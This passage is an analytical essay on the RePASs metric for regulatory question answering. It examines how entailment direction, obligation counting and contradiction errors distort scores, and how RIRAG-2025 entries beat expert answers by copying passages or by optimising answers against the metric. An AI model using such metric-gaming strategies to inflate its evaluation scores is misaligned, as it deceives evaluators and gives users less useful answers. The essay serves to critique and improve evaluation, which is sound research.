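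People can disagree about which sentences in a rulebook count as obligations, because many are not plain duties. One ObliQA question asks for examples of conduct that the regulator has found compliant or non-compliant. Its two passages explain that the regulator has to show that a person is culpable and will consider the standards that apply to that person's role. These sentences arguably state duties, but of the regulator rather than the firm. If the extractor marks none of them, $M$ is zero and the formula is undefined, so a programmer has to choose a value. Permissions, definitions and exemptions cause similar trouble. A firm may most need to know that a rule doesn't apply to it, but an obligation extractor isn't designed to mark exemptions.

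Counting obligations by sentence also distorts the total. In one ADGM rule, a single sentence with two lettered parts requires the manager of a certain type of fund to run it in line with its constitution and the law, and to maintain a register of unitholders. If the software doesn't split the sentence, an answer that states only one duty doesn't entail it and may get no credit. In *MST-R*, an independent analysis of the metric, Malviya, Dhingra and Singh (2024) also found nearly identical passages within and across ADGM documents. An obligation that appears in two retrieved passages counts twice, which inflates the total.

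The extractor takes only the passages as input, so a developer can also run it while the system is writing answers. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024) describes a competition entry that did this.

### Which text must entail which

Swapping premise and hypothesis changes the result of an NLI test, and the paper is inconsistent about their order in the coverage score. The coverage equation puts the obligation first and the answer sentence second. The equation for $E_s$ puts the premise first, so by the same convention the obligation would have to entail the answer sentence. But the explanation below the coverage equation defines the probability as that of the answer sentence entailing the obligation. Malviya and colleagues repeat both the equation and the explanation. Deußer and colleagues also put the obligation first in the equation and describe the answer as entailing it.

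The direction of entailment determines what $OC_s$ measures. If the answer sentence must entail the obligation, it gets credit only when it states the whole duty, including conditions and deadlines, which fits the stated aim of capturing every obligation. If the obligation must entail the answer sentence, $OC_s$ is a second measure of support, and a sentence can claim much less than the rule and still count as covering it.

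The explanation is therefore probably what Gokhan and colleagues intended, but the score depends on the code. The *Resources* page of RegNLP, the group behind the dataset, lists an official code repository for RePASs. Other researchers may have written their own version from the equation, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the order of the two texts is reported with it.

In one experiment, Malviya and colleagues copied the retrieved passages and removed the sentence endings, which turned each answer into one very long sentence. That sentence entails every obligation in it, but no single obligation entails the whole sentence. Coverage was 0.786, which suggests that their code used the answer as the premise. However, $E_s$ was 0.715 for the same answers, and it should have been close to zero because no single passage sentence entails the whole answer. Unless many of the answers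 had only one sentence to begin with, the small NLI model was responding to shared words rather than the logical relation. The larger model may do the same, so the coverage score is only weak evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose the retrieved passages contain two obligations: "A firm must keep a register of its clients" and "A firm must update its client register within five days of any change." Consider five answers:

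- **Copy:** both rules, word for word.
- **Paraphrase:** "Firms have to maintain a client register and correct it no later than five days after something changes."
- **Vague answer:** "Firms have duties concerning client registers."
- **Half-false answer:** "A firm must keep a register of its clients. It does not have to update the register."
- **Non-answer:** "Compliance is important for every business."

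The rules, answers and probabilities behind the scores below are invented. The table gives the coverage score and the composite for each order of premise and hypothesis.

| Answer | $E_s$ | $C_s$ | $OC_s$ if the answer must entail the rule | RePASs | $OC_s$ if the rule must entail the answer | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 1.0 | 0.993 |
| Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.717 | 0.0 | 0.383 |
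| Vague answer | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.643 | 1.0 | 0.977 |
| Half-false answer | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.5 | 0.513 |
| Non-answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.333 | 0.0 | 0.333 |

The paraphrase is complete and correct, and it is the answer most people would want. Its $E_s$ is low because each rule supports only half of the sentence. If coverage requires the answer to entail the rule, the paraphrase gets full coverage, which partly offsets the low $E_s$, and the composite is (0.20 − 0.05 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.717. If coverage requires the rule to entail the answer, coverage is zero because neither rule alone entails it, and the composite falls to 0.383. The paraphrase then scores only slightly above the non-answer and well below the half-false answer, which would lead a firm to break the second rule.

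The vague answer says only that firms have duties concerning client registers. Both rules entail this, so when the rule is the premise, the answer covers every obligation and scores 0.977. When the answer is the premise, it covers none, but it still scores 0.643, only 0.074 below the paraphrase, because its support is almost perfect.

The copy scores higher in both cases. Malviya and colleagues prove that this holds generally, assuming that the NLI model gives a probability of 1 to a sentence entailing itself and that no two sentences in the rulebooks contradict each other once the model has the context of both. An answer made of all the retrieved passages then has $E_s = 1$, $C_s = 0$ and $OC_s = 1$, so its RePASs is 1. Real NLI models don't fully satisfy either assumption, but copied passages still scored higher than every other kind of answer in the RIRAG-2025 competition.

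### What the composite rewards

The non-answer scores 0.333 because of the added 1 in the formula. Any answer that is neutral to every passage sentence gets the same score, whether it is an empty phrase or a correct statement about a rule that the system failed to retrieve. An answer scores below 0.333 only if its $C_s$ is larger than its $E_s$ and $OC_s$ combined. A score of 0.4 is therefore only about 0.07 above the score of a non-answer, even though the scale starts at 0.

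The three parts have equal weight, so a gain in one can offset an error in another. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer misstates a rule, $E_s$ falls by at most 0.1 and $C_s$ rises by at most 0.1, which lowers the composite by at most 0.067. Covering one more obligation out of five adds 0.2 to $OC_s$, enough to offset that loss, though few compliance officers would accept a misstated rule in exchange for the added coverage.

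Two systems can also reach similar composites in very different ways. Deußer and colleagues had several small language models answer 150 ObliQA questions from retrieved passages, some with prompting alone and some after fine-tuning:

| Model | $E_s$ | $C_s$ | $OC_s$ | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, prompted | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.877 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.926 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.725 |
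| Teuken-7B, prompted | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
| Teuken-7B, fine-tuned | 0.877 | 0.134 | 0.397 | 0.713 |

Deußer and colleagues found that DeepSeek had the highest composite score of any model they tested. It listed the obligations in the passages exhaustively, but much of what it wrote had no direct support in any single sentence of the passages. Qwen covered less than half as many obligations, but its answers were far better supported and had fewer apparent contradictions. The researchers point out that the composite can't show which answers would be more useful for compliance, and they report its three parts separately.

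The Teuken rows show that better answers can lower one of the component scores. Before fine-tuning, Teuken wrote short answers that closely paraphrased one passage. After fine-tuning on 150 to 200 GPT-4o-mini answers that listed every obligation in the supplied passages, it wrote longer answers that drew on several rules. Its $E_s$ fell from 0.944 to 0.877 because some sentences now combined rules.

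Coverage generally favours long answers. Teuken's coverage fell from 0.332 to 0.259 when Deußer and colleagues added three short solved examples to its original prompt. They suspect the model imitated the length of the examples and stopped listing obligations.

### Obligations that the question did not ask about

RePASs uses neither the question nor a reference answer, as Malviya and colleagues note. If the system retrieves the same passages for two different questions, a given answer gets the same score for both.

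An answer therefore loses coverage for omitting any obligation in the retrieved passages, even an irrelevant one. Suppose a question concerns two obligations, and the retriever also returns passages with six others. An answer that states only the right two has a coverage of 0.25. It would have scored 1.0 if only the relevant passages had been retrieved, so the six irrelevant obligations lower its composite score by 0.25. An answer that lists all eight gets full coverage, although the reader has to search it for the two that are relevant.

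This can happen even with the passages that ObliQA pairs with a question. One question is about what the manager of a Passported Fund should monitor to confirm that the fund complies with its constitution and ADGM legislation. One of its two passages is the rule about the constitution and the register of unitholders. The other requires financial institutions with reporting duties to set up systems for complying with a cabinet resolution. The question isn't about the register or the resolution, but an answer that omits either can lose coverage.

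Developers reduce this problem by filtering the retrieved passages. Gokhan and colleagues retrieve ten passages, drop those with a relevance score below 0.7, and cut off the ranking where the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next. Deußer and colleagues use the same thresholds but always keep at least one passage. They explain that weakly relevant passages add obligations, so the metric penalises the answer for the retriever's mistakes.

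Coverage counts only the obligations in the passages that remain after filtering, so a system loses no points for omitting an obligation that its retriever missed or its filter removed. A system that keeps one passage and copies it can get full coverage while leaving out the rule that decides the case. Coverage scores are also hard to compare between systems with different retrievers, because each system has a different list of obligations to cover.

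### The test on expert answers

Gokhan and colleagues tested RePASs on real questions for which ADGM experts had supplied the relevant obligations and an answer. The experts' answers had an average RePASs of 0.810, with an $E_s$ of 0.764, a $C_s$ of 0.334 and an $OC_s$ of 1.000. Gokhan and colleagues conclude that RePASs "aligns well with expert judgments" and treat the experts' score as an approximate upper bound for automated systems.

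Experts wrote the answers in this test, but nobody rated them or any others, so there are no human scores to correlate with RePASs. The test also contains no bad answers, so a metric that gave every answer full marks would do better than RePASs. Some of the metrics that RePASs is meant to improve on also did better. On the same answers, ROUGE-1 had an F1 of 0.922 and FactCC scored 0.857.

Gokhan and colleagues object that those metrics don't check whether an answer includes every obligation. The objection is fair, but their test can't show that RePASs does this well, because RePASs found no omissions in any of the expert answers. A useful test would remove one duty or change one deadline in an answer and check whether the score fell. Gokhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't compare RePASs on existing benchmarks, since none of those measure obligation coverage.

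The ROUGE scores suggest why coverage was perfect. Recall was 1.000 for single words, word pairs, and the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Precision was between 0.85 and 0.86. One text must therefore contain all of the other, in the original order, with a little wording added. The paper doesn't specify which two texts it compared, but they are most likely the experts' answers and the obligations that the experts supplied. If so, the experts mostly quoted the rules. A quoted rule passes the coverage test whichever text is the premise, so the result doesn't show whether RePASs can recognise a paraphrased obligation.

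That ability matters for answers by language models, which usually paraphrase. Gokhan and colleagues report a composite of 0.583 for GPT-4 with passages from BM25, a standard keyword retriever. Coverage was only 0.220, although GPT-4 was prompted to integrate all the obligations in the passages. The composite does not show whether GPT-4 left most of them out, stated them in words that the NLI model scored below 0.7, or ignored obligations that had nothing to do with the question.

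Published $E_s$ values for model-written answers vary so much that the setup must matter as well. Malviya and colleagues report 0.215 for Llama 3.1 8B, while Deußer and colleagues report between 0.605 and 0.971 for models of similar size. Malviya and colleagues attribute Llama's low score to paraphrase and to sentences that mix facts from several sources, but the other models must also have paraphrased to some extent. Differences in prompts, filtering or sentence splitting may explain part of the gap. Until someone runs the same answers through both setups, a RePASs score from one paper is not a sound benchmark for another.

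### Contradictions between compatible rules

The experts' answers mostly quote the rulebooks, yet their contradiction score of 0.334 is higher than the 0.238 that Gokhan and colleagues reported for GPT-4. It is more likely that the NLI model flags compatible rules as contradictory than that regulatory experts contradict the regulations more than a language model does.

Malviya and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing ADGM passages with each other, using a larger NLI model than the one in RePASs. In one pair, the first passage requires a Foreign Fund Manager to comply with a chapter of the rules because it manages a domestic fund, and the second requires a Foreign Fund Manager to be supervised by a financial regulator. A manager can easily do both, so the pair should have been neutral, but the model put the probability of contradiction at 0.5 or more. It did the same for another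 pair that should have been neutral, in which one passage is about what an annual report should contain on the audit committee and the other is about protecting shareholders' rights.

Models trained on pairs of sentences about a single scene can be expected to make such errors. The formula magnifies them by taking the maximum, so one spurious conflict with any passage sentence is enough to give an answer sentence a high contradiction score.

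RePASs may penalize answers that correctly state an exception. Suppose a rulebook requires every firm to keep a register of clients, then exempts firms with fewer than ten clients. Read without context, the two sentences conflict. An expert would state both, because the answer would otherwise be wrong for small firms, but each sentence could then get a high contradiction score against the other's source. An answer that omitted the exemption would have only one such sentence, and it might not lose any coverage, since an exemption is not an obligation.

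Deußer and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied RePASs to questions about Australian case law. Contradiction scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, compared with 0.13 to 0.37 on ObliQA, even though the retriever found the right passage more often. Judgments set out arguments that the court later rejects, so a correct summary of the ruling conflicts with those arguments, and the metric penalizes the answer.

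But quoting alone doesn't always produce a high $C_s$. Malviya and colleagues measured only 0.076 for copied passages, less than a quarter of the experts' figure. The experts' added wording may have caused some of the difference, or their answers may have combined more rules and exceptions. The published averages aren't detailed enough to distinguish these explanations.

Malviya and colleagues also gave the NLI model more context by comparing windows of several sentences instead of single ones. With windows of four sentences, the contradiction score of Llama's answers fell from 0.091 to 0.029, $E_s$ rose from 0.215 to 0.362, and coverage barely changed. In a separate test on news summaries, only the large version of the NLI model made good use of the extra context, but RePASs computes $E_s$ and $C_s$ with the extra-small version.

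## The RIRAG-2025 competition: copied passages outscore expert answers

RePASs got its first large outside test in a competition that its four developers ran in January 2025. Nineteen teams took part, and 16 of them also submitted papers (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Shared Task RIRAG-2025*). The teams built their systems on the public ObliQA data. The organisers then gave them 446 new questions without the matching passages. Each system had to retrieve passages from the ADGM rulebooks and turn them into a concise, accurate answer. The organisers scored the answers only with RePASs.

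The table shows a selection of the entries. The last row gives the experts' scores from the paper that introduced RePASs.

| Entry | $E_s$ | $C_s$ | $OC_s$ | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic aiDias, best entry | 0.987 | 0.062 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| Ocean's Eleven, best entry | 0.986 | 0.065 | 0.991 | 0.971 |
| Athens, obligations joined verbatim | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Athens, answers chosen and refined | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
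| AICOE, GPT-4o | 0.827 | 0.254 | 0.230 | 0.601 |
| Athens, obligations rewritten one by one | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Organisers' baseline, GPT-4 | 0.310 | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.455 |
| ADGM experts, on other questions | 0.764 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.810 |

The top three teams scored at least 0.947, and no other team scored above 0.601. The top three also beat the 0.810 that Gokhan and colleagues had measured for answers by ADGM experts, though the comparison is rough because the experts answered different questions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation on Regulatory Documents* (Chasandras, 2025), a thesis based on the Athens team's work, cites a higher expert score of 0.859 from Gokhan and colleagues' paper, which the top three also beat. More than half of the gap between Indic aiDias and the experts' 0.810 comes from $C_s$, the part of the metric in which the NLI model often mistakes compatible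 rules for contradictions. The rest comes from $E_s$, probably because the experts added some wording of their own.

The competition's baseline, GPT-4 with BM25 passages, had an $E_s$ of only 0.310, whereas the original paper reported an $E_s$ of 0.769 and a score of 0.583 for the same combination. The baseline's retrieval figures match those for the public test set to three decimal places, so the organisers may not have run it on the hidden questions.

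The bottom entry on the leaderboard, from the team JurisCore, scored 0.163, less than half of what an irrelevant answer would get. The score was this low because the NLI model gave the entry's sentences an average contradiction score of 0.716.

### Three systems from Athens

The three entries from the Athens University of Economics and Business share the same retrieval step, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of wording. According to Chasandras, all three filter the retrieved passages and then run RePASs's own obligation extractor on what remains. They differ in what they do with the extracted sentences.

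The entry that scored 0.947 copies the extracted obligations word for word and joins them, without using a language model to write any of the answer. If the extractor finds no obligation in a passage, the system includes the whole passage. Chasandras presents the entry as an attack on the metric, not as a system to deploy.

The entry that scored 0.562 rewrites the extracted sentences. It gives a language model the question and one sentence at a time, has the model write a partial answer for each, and then joins the partial answers.

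Both entries start from the same obligations, so the fall of 0.385 is mostly due to wording. Nearly all of it comes from $E_s$, which dropped from 0.986 to 0.375, and coverage, which dropped from 0.951 to 0.423. The NLI model mostly stopped detecting that the rewritten sentences matched the rules, but it found few new conflicts between them, as $C_s$ rose by only 0.014.

For example, suppose the rule is "A firm must keep a record of each complaint for six years" and the rewritten version is "You need to hold on to complaint records for six years." A compliance officer would treat them as the same duty. But neither sentence identifies "you" as a firm, so an NLI model could reasonably label the pair neutral in both directions.

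Some of the fall may still reflect real differences in content. A model that has to answer a question from an irrelevant obligation may leave out most of that obligation, or add a sentence linking it to the question that no passage supports. In the thesis's version of the system, a program tests each partial answer with the metric's own coverage check, and the model has up to three attempts to write one that entails the obligation. Coverage on the public test set still reached only 0.424. A current language model seems unlikely to fail that often to restate a single sentence, so the checker probably missed many accurate restatements.

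The third entry, which scored 0.639, uses the metric to select and revise ordinary answers. The model writes several complete answers to each question (five in the thesis), and the program keeps the one with the highest RePASs. The program then deletes sentences with above-average contradiction scores unless they cover an obligation, asks the model to add any missing obligations, and repeats the cycle. This is a version of the search that Deutsch and colleagues ran on other reference-free metrics. Choosing the best draft raised the average score from 0.506 to 0.611, and later revisions added only about 0.03.

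The entry had the lowest contradiction score reported for any complete set of answers, but the deletion step could make an answer worse. If the NLI model flags a correct sentence about an exemption for small firms, the program deletes the sentence because it doesn't state an obligation. Someone at a small firm who read the answer would then think the duty applied to them.

Chasandras later replaced the OpenAI model in this system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and reached 0.807 on the same 446 questions, a gain of 0.168 that nearly matched the experts' 0.810. Chasandras attributes the gain to more stable and accurate output from the new model, but Gemini may instead have stayed closer to the source wording. To write the prompt, Chasandras had shown GPT-4o the definition of RePASs and some scored answers and asked how to raise the scores. The resulting prompt includes the instruction to "use the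 exact terminology and structure from the obligations where applicable". A model that followed this instruction more literally would score higher even if its answers were no more useful. Nobody rated the answers from either version, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

### How Ocean's Eleven produced its answers

Ocean's Eleven finished 0.002 behind the winner, but its method is less clear. The organisers' summary lists Llama-3.1-8B with two decoding techniques and doesn't mention copying. *RAGulator* (Aushev, Kratkov and colleagues, 2025) is almost certainly the team's paper. It doesn't give a team name, but it uses the same retrievers, language model and decoding techniques.

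They tried five ways of producing answers on the public test data:

| Method | RePASs |
|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary decoding | 0.486 |
| Llama, classifier-free guidance | 0.592 |
| Llama, context-aware decoding | 0.643 |
| Llama, beam search | 0.701 |
| One passage, unchanged | 0.950 |

Llama's prompt included the metric's three requirements, almost as the developers had stated them. With ordinary decoding, Llama still scored only 0.486, close to the GPT-4 baseline.

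Classifier-free guidance and context-aware decoding both push the model to rely more on the supplied documents. Context-aware decoding compares the model's word probabilities with and without the documents and boosts the words that the documents make more likely. Beam search keeps several candidate texts as it writes, here four, and returns the most probable one. When the prompt contains the relevant rules, that text may simply repeat them. That would explain why beam search did best of the four versions, but Aushev and colleagues did not measure how much each version copied.

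They also do not identify the method they submitted. The scores are strong evidence of copying. Llama's best result was 0.701, while the three entries from Ocean's Eleven scored between 0.945 and 0.971. All three had an $E_s$ of 0.986, the same as for the Athens team's joined obligations. Chasandras also concludes that the top two teams appear to have joined passages.

Aushev and colleagues write that they output only the top-ranked passage, but their results table calls it the "target passage", which could instead mean the passage that ObliQA pairs with the question. If the competition entries also consisted of a single passage, they could have reached their coverage of 0.99 only if the metric compared each answer with little more than that passage. A system could then score 0.97 while leaving out every obligation in the other nine passages it retrieved.

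Aushev and colleagues were surprised by the result and took it as a sign that simple strategies can be efficient. The winning team drew a different conclusion.

### Joined passages against a written answer

Malviya and colleagues, who competed as Indic aiDias, also won the retrieval part of the competition. Their retriever merges the results of four search methods, then reorders them with a model trained on ObliQA. Their answers took much less work. The organisers list an "identity function", which returns its input unchanged, among the team's methods.

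On the public data, Malviya and colleagues compared joined passages with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which they had prompted to synthesise the passages into a single answer. Llama's answers scored 0.41 and the joined passages 0.947, which happens to equal the Athens team's score in the competition. The joined passages still scored 0.801 without sentence endings.

They then asked an LLM judge to rate both kinds of answer from 1 to 4, where 2 means "mostly not helpful", 3 means "mostly helpful", and 4 means relevant, direct, detailed and complete. The order reversed, with Llama's answers averaging 3.91 and the joined passages 2.82.

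This doesn't show that Llama's answers were better overall. The judge model received only the question and the answer, so it couldn't check whether the rulebooks supported what Llama wrote. A fluent, well-organised answer with an invented deadline could still get a 4. RePASs, by contrast, uses the passages but not the question. Malviya and colleagues don't name the judge model, and if it was Llama, it may have scored answers in its own style higher. The average score was 3.91 out of 4, which leaves almost no room to separate good answers from adequate ones.

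The joined passages were rated 2.82, close to "mostly helpful", which suggests that the retriever had usually found something relevant. The judge presumably marked them down for how they answered the question, which RePASs can't measure.

### Why copying reaches the maximum

To prove that joined passages get the highest possible RePASs, Malviya and colleagues assume that a rulebook sentence entails itself with probability 1 and contradicts itself with probability 0, and that no two rulebook sentences contradict each other in context.

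Suppose every answer sentence $a_i$ is a copy of the passage sentence $p_i$, and the answer leaves nothing out. In the notation used earlier for the three component scores,

$$e_i \ge \mathrm{ent}(p_i, p_i) = 1, \qquad c_i = \max_j\,\mathrm{con}(p_j, p_i) = 0, \qquad g_k \ge \mathrm{ent}(o_k, o_k) = 1 > 0.7$$

Each answer sentence is fully supported by the passage sentence it copies, no passage sentence contradicts it, and each obligation passes the coverage test because the answer contains a copy of it. The composite score is therefore $(1 - 0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1$.

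The first assumption is nearly true in practice, since joined passages had an $E_s$ of 0.986. The second is weaker because RePASs compares isolated sentences without the context that the assumption requires. Malviya and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, adding this context changes the definition of the metric.

But copying would still do well if only the first assumption held. A copied answer would then score $1 - C_s/3$, which is 0.889 if its $C_s$ is as high as the experts' 0.334. Even if the NLI model gave every copied sentence a contradiction probability of 1, the answer would score 0.667, more than the Athens team's 0.639 for model-written answers selected partly by their scores on the metric.

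The proof also doesn't depend on the question or on whether the passages are relevant, so a system that retrieved ten passages on the wrong subject and copied them would score 1. Consistent with this, the RePASs scores of Indic aiDias and Ocean's Eleven differed by only 0.002, although Indic aiDias had 78.7% of the relevant passages among its first ten results and Ocean's Eleven had 68.6%.

Comparing windows of four sentences instead of single sentences raised the composite score of Llama's answers only from 0.41 to 0.49. Wider windows can't remove the advantage of copying, because a copied window entails itself. Malviya and colleagues therefore call for additional measures of relevance, accuracy, brevity and style.

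### The organisers' response

In their overview, Gokhan and colleagues praise the leading teams for high entailment, few contradictions and good obligation coverage. Later they acknowledge that RePASs has a limited ability to deal with answers that reproduce passages verbatim, and that it doesn't measure fluency or cohesion. They propose a penalty for excessive copying based on semantic similarity thresholds, and an LLM judge for fluency and cohesion.

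A similarity threshold would be hard to set because texts that mean the same thing have high semantic similarity. A penalty strict enough to catch lightly edited copies could also catch accurate paraphrases, and it could lower the ADGM experts' scores, since they seem to have mostly quoted the rules. A fluency check would do little against copying, because most sentences in a rulebook are grammatical and carefully edited. A cohesion check is more likely to work, since ten unrelated passages in a row don't read as one answer. Even with these changes, the formula would still not include the question.

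Ten months after the competition, Gokhan and Briscoe (2025), in *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations*, still scored answers using RePASs without either addition. Deußer and colleagues used the original formula and NLI models as late as September 2026.

Gokhan and Briscoe's main contribution is ObliQA-MP, a set of 2,976 questions that each need at least two passages. They began with 13,191 candidate questions and 31,037 question-passage pairs that had already passed the NLI filter used to build ObliQA. GPT-4.1 then labelled each pair:

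| Label | Meaning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Directly connected | The passage answers the question | 13.6% |
| Indirectly connected | It gives related context | 66.0% |
| Not connected | It is irrelevant | 20.5% |

Gokhan and Briscoe removed 3,872 questions with fewer than two connected passages and another 6,343 that no passage answered directly. They explain that the NLI model can label a passage as entailing a question even when the passage doesn't contain an answer, which is typical of general statements about compliance.

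The 20.5% is an estimate by another model, GPT-4.1, and Gokhan and Briscoe note that experts have yet to audit it. ADGM's experts had earlier marked fewer than 4% of passages as irrelevant, but they reviewed a different sample, and questions with several passages give the filter more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4.1 was also lenient at least once. For the question about how the manager of a Passported Fund should monitor compliance, it marked the passage about a cabinet resolution as indirectly connected, even though it gave as its reason that the passage doesn't mention fund managers or Passported Funds.

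The finding shows that an entailment label from this small NLI model is a poor sign that a passage is relevant to a question. This matters for RePASs, which uses the same model to compute $E_s$ and $C_s$. But it isn't direct evidence of errors in those scores, because the filter used questions as hypotheses and the metric uses answer sentences.

### An instruction that lowers the score

In their own prompt, Gokhan and Briscoe tell the model to include every obligation relevant to the question and to leave out the others, even if they appear in the passages. RePASs penalises answers that do this, because its coverage score counts every obligation in the passages, relevant or not.

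In one of their examples, the question is what an authorised firm must do to resolve a breach of sanctions in a timely fashion. The model's answer has three points: the firm must have the power to take emergency action, be able to sanction those who caused the problem, and notify the regulator. The two passages contain two further requirements, about keeping sanctioned commodities out of the firm's business and complying with all other notification rules, which the model leaves out as instructed. If the extractor marks all five sentences as obligations, coverage can't exceed 0.6. An otherwise perfect answer would then score 0.867, while a copy of both passages would score 1.

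The prompt also tells the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in retrieved passages" if the passages are incomplete or contradict each other. For a compliance officer, this warning is far better than a confident answer based on the wrong rules. Under RePASs, the warning would score about 0.333, like any other non-answer, while a copy of the same inadequate passages would score close to 1.

Gokhan and Briscoe's best system scored 0.509, with an $E_s$ of 0.462 and coverage of 0.198. Their earlier approach, a fusion-based retriever paired with a GPT model, scored 0.437. They attribute the improvement mainly to the new prompt. However, the new prompt with BM25 passages scored only 0.451, so most of the gain seems to have come from better retrieval, which also changed the passages given to the metric. The comparison doesn't include copied passages, which would probably have scored above 0.9,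 judging by the competition. This makes 0.509 hard to read as a measure of answer quality.

### When a quotation is a good answer

Copying can be defended in this field because the difference between "must" and "should" can decide whether a firm has broken a rule, and a paraphrase may blur it. Gokhan and Briscoe prompt the model to preserve such words for this reason. A quotation also lets an expert check the rule without wondering what the model changed. About three quarters of ObliQA's questions have a single relevant passage, and an expert may need only a quotation of it. One question asks what kind of procedures a third-party provider must have for major operational and security incidents. A paraphrase would add little to the matching passage, a single sentence that requires effective incident management procedures, including for detecting and classifying such incidents.

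The case is weaker for a reader without legal training. Chasandras points out that the rules use specialised legal and financial language, and that it may be unclear how an obligation helps to answer the question. The reader must also work out how a copied rule applies to a particular firm, or which of two rules takes priority.

Even for an expert, the value of a quotation depends on who selected it and how much they left out. The average ObliQA question has 1.32 relevant passages, and the average passage has 2.11 sentences, so the relevant text is usually about three sentences long. An answer that joins ten average passages is about 21 sentences long. The expert could have read those passages in the search results, so copying them all adds nothing to retrieval.

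RePASs nevertheless favours the longer version, because an answer that quotes only the relevant passage loses coverage for the obligations in the other nine.

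## A 2026 control: answers written without passages score almost as well

Copied passages get a high RePASs because they match the rulebooks word for word. Deußer and colleagues tested the opposite case by giving two small language models questions from ObliQA without any passages. They then scored these closed-book answers against the passages that their retriever had found for the same questions. For comparison, they also had the same models answer with the passages in the prompt.

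| Model | Setting | Questions | $E_s$ | $C_s$ | $OC_s$ | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Closed-book | 132 | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With passages | 150 | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B | Closed-book | 89 | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | With passages | 150 | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

Retrieval raised each model's score by only 0.011. An irrelevant answer scores 0.333, and Qwen's gain over that baseline without passages was about 97% of its gain with them. When Deußer and colleagues added three solved examples to Teuken's prompt alongside the passages, its score fell to 0.662, the same as with neither passages nor examples.

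The retriever worked fairly well, ranking the right passage in its top ten 77% of the time, up from 26% for the language model it was built on. But answers written without its passages got nearly the same RePASs scores.

Deußer and colleagues also read the closed-book answers. These read as plausible regulatory prose but misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing, and the researchers conclude that a gap of 0.01 clearly understates the value of retrieval. However, they don't report how many errors they found or describe a similar reading of the answers written with passages, so it is unclear how much better those answers were.

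Another weakness is that 18 of Qwen's questions and 61 of Teuken's are missing from the closed-book results, and Deußer and colleagues don't say why. They call the closed-book figures indicative, but argue that the effect is too large for the difference in samples to explain. If the models had failed to answer the missing questions, and each failure counted as a non-answer at 0.333, the closed-book averages would fall to 0.618 for Qwen and 0.528 for Teuken. Qwen's result would still be striking under this pessimistic assumption, but Teuken's would be much less so.

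### How the three parts cancel out

Each part of RePASs contributes a third of its value to the composite, so the effect of removing the passages can be split as follows:

| Change without passages | Qwen | Teuken |
|---|---|---|
| Lower coverage | −0.044 | −0.028 |
| Lower entailment | −0.004 | −0.036 |
| Lower contradiction | +0.036 | +0.053 |
| Total | −0.012 | −0.011 |

Qwen's total differs slightly from the published gap because of rounding. Both models covered fewer obligations without the passages, as expected, but they regained most of the loss by seeming to contradict the passages less. Deußer and colleagues write that only coverage clearly separates the two settings. That is true of Qwen, but Teuken's entailment fell more than its coverage did (0.108 versus 0.085).

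They attribute the scores to the vagueness of the answers. For example, when asked how long a firm must keep complaint records, a closed-book model might answer, "Firms must keep appropriate records of complaints." This statement has to match only one passage sentence, and it matches the six-year rule. It also gives no period, deadline or exception that could conflict with a passage. A model that has read the rule will answer "six years", which is more useful, but the NLI model may wrongly find that this conflicts with a rule about some other record.

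The way ObliQA was built may also help closed-book answers. The NLI model that computes $E_s$ also filtered the dataset, favouring questions that it classified as entailed by their passages. A closed-book answer that mostly rephrases the question as a statement could therefore score well if the retriever found the original passage. Deußer and colleagues did not test this.

The low contradiction scores are harder to reconcile with the errors found in the answers, since a misstated rule should contradict the real one. Some errors may have been missing conditions, which make a statement incomplete without contradicting the rule. In other cases the retriever may not have found the relevant rule, or the NLI model may have missed the conflict. A simple check would be to score each answer against the passages for a different question. If $E_s$ stayed near 0.88, it would be measuring something other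 than support from the right passages.

### Why long lists score well

A vague answer scores well on RePASs because it says little that could count against it, but an exhaustive list can score even higher, as DeepSeek's top score of 0.735 showed. Judged by $E_s$, the passages supported DeepSeek's answers less than they supported the answers Qwen wrote without seeing the passages. Compared with Qwen using the same passages and type of prompt, DeepSeek gained 0.192 from coverage but lost 0.067 on entailment and 0.059 on contradiction.

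The formula makes this trade worthwhile in most cases. Suppose an answer has $N$ sentences and the passages contain $M$ obligations. Adding a sentence that covers one more obligation, and has an entailment score $e$ and a contradiction score $c$, changes the composite by

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{(e - c) - (E_s - C_s)}{N+1}\right)$$

The first term is the gain in coverage, and the second is the effect on the two averages. Suppose an answer has nine sentences, there are ten obligations, and $E_s - C_s$ is 0.7, about the same as Qwen's with passages. The new sentence then raises the composite as long as $e - c$ is above −0.3. A sentence with an entailment score of 0.25 and a contradiction score of 0.5 would improve the result, even though the NLI model rates it as more likely to contradict the passages than to follow from them. The longer the answer is, the less such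 a sentence lowers the averages.

Deußer and colleagues suggest that long lists also benefit by diluting the average contradiction score. This can happen if the added sentences contradict the passages less than the rest of the answer does. But DeepSeek's $C_s$ of 0.365 was the highest of any system they tested on ObliQA, so dilution can't have helped it much.

### Contradiction in case law

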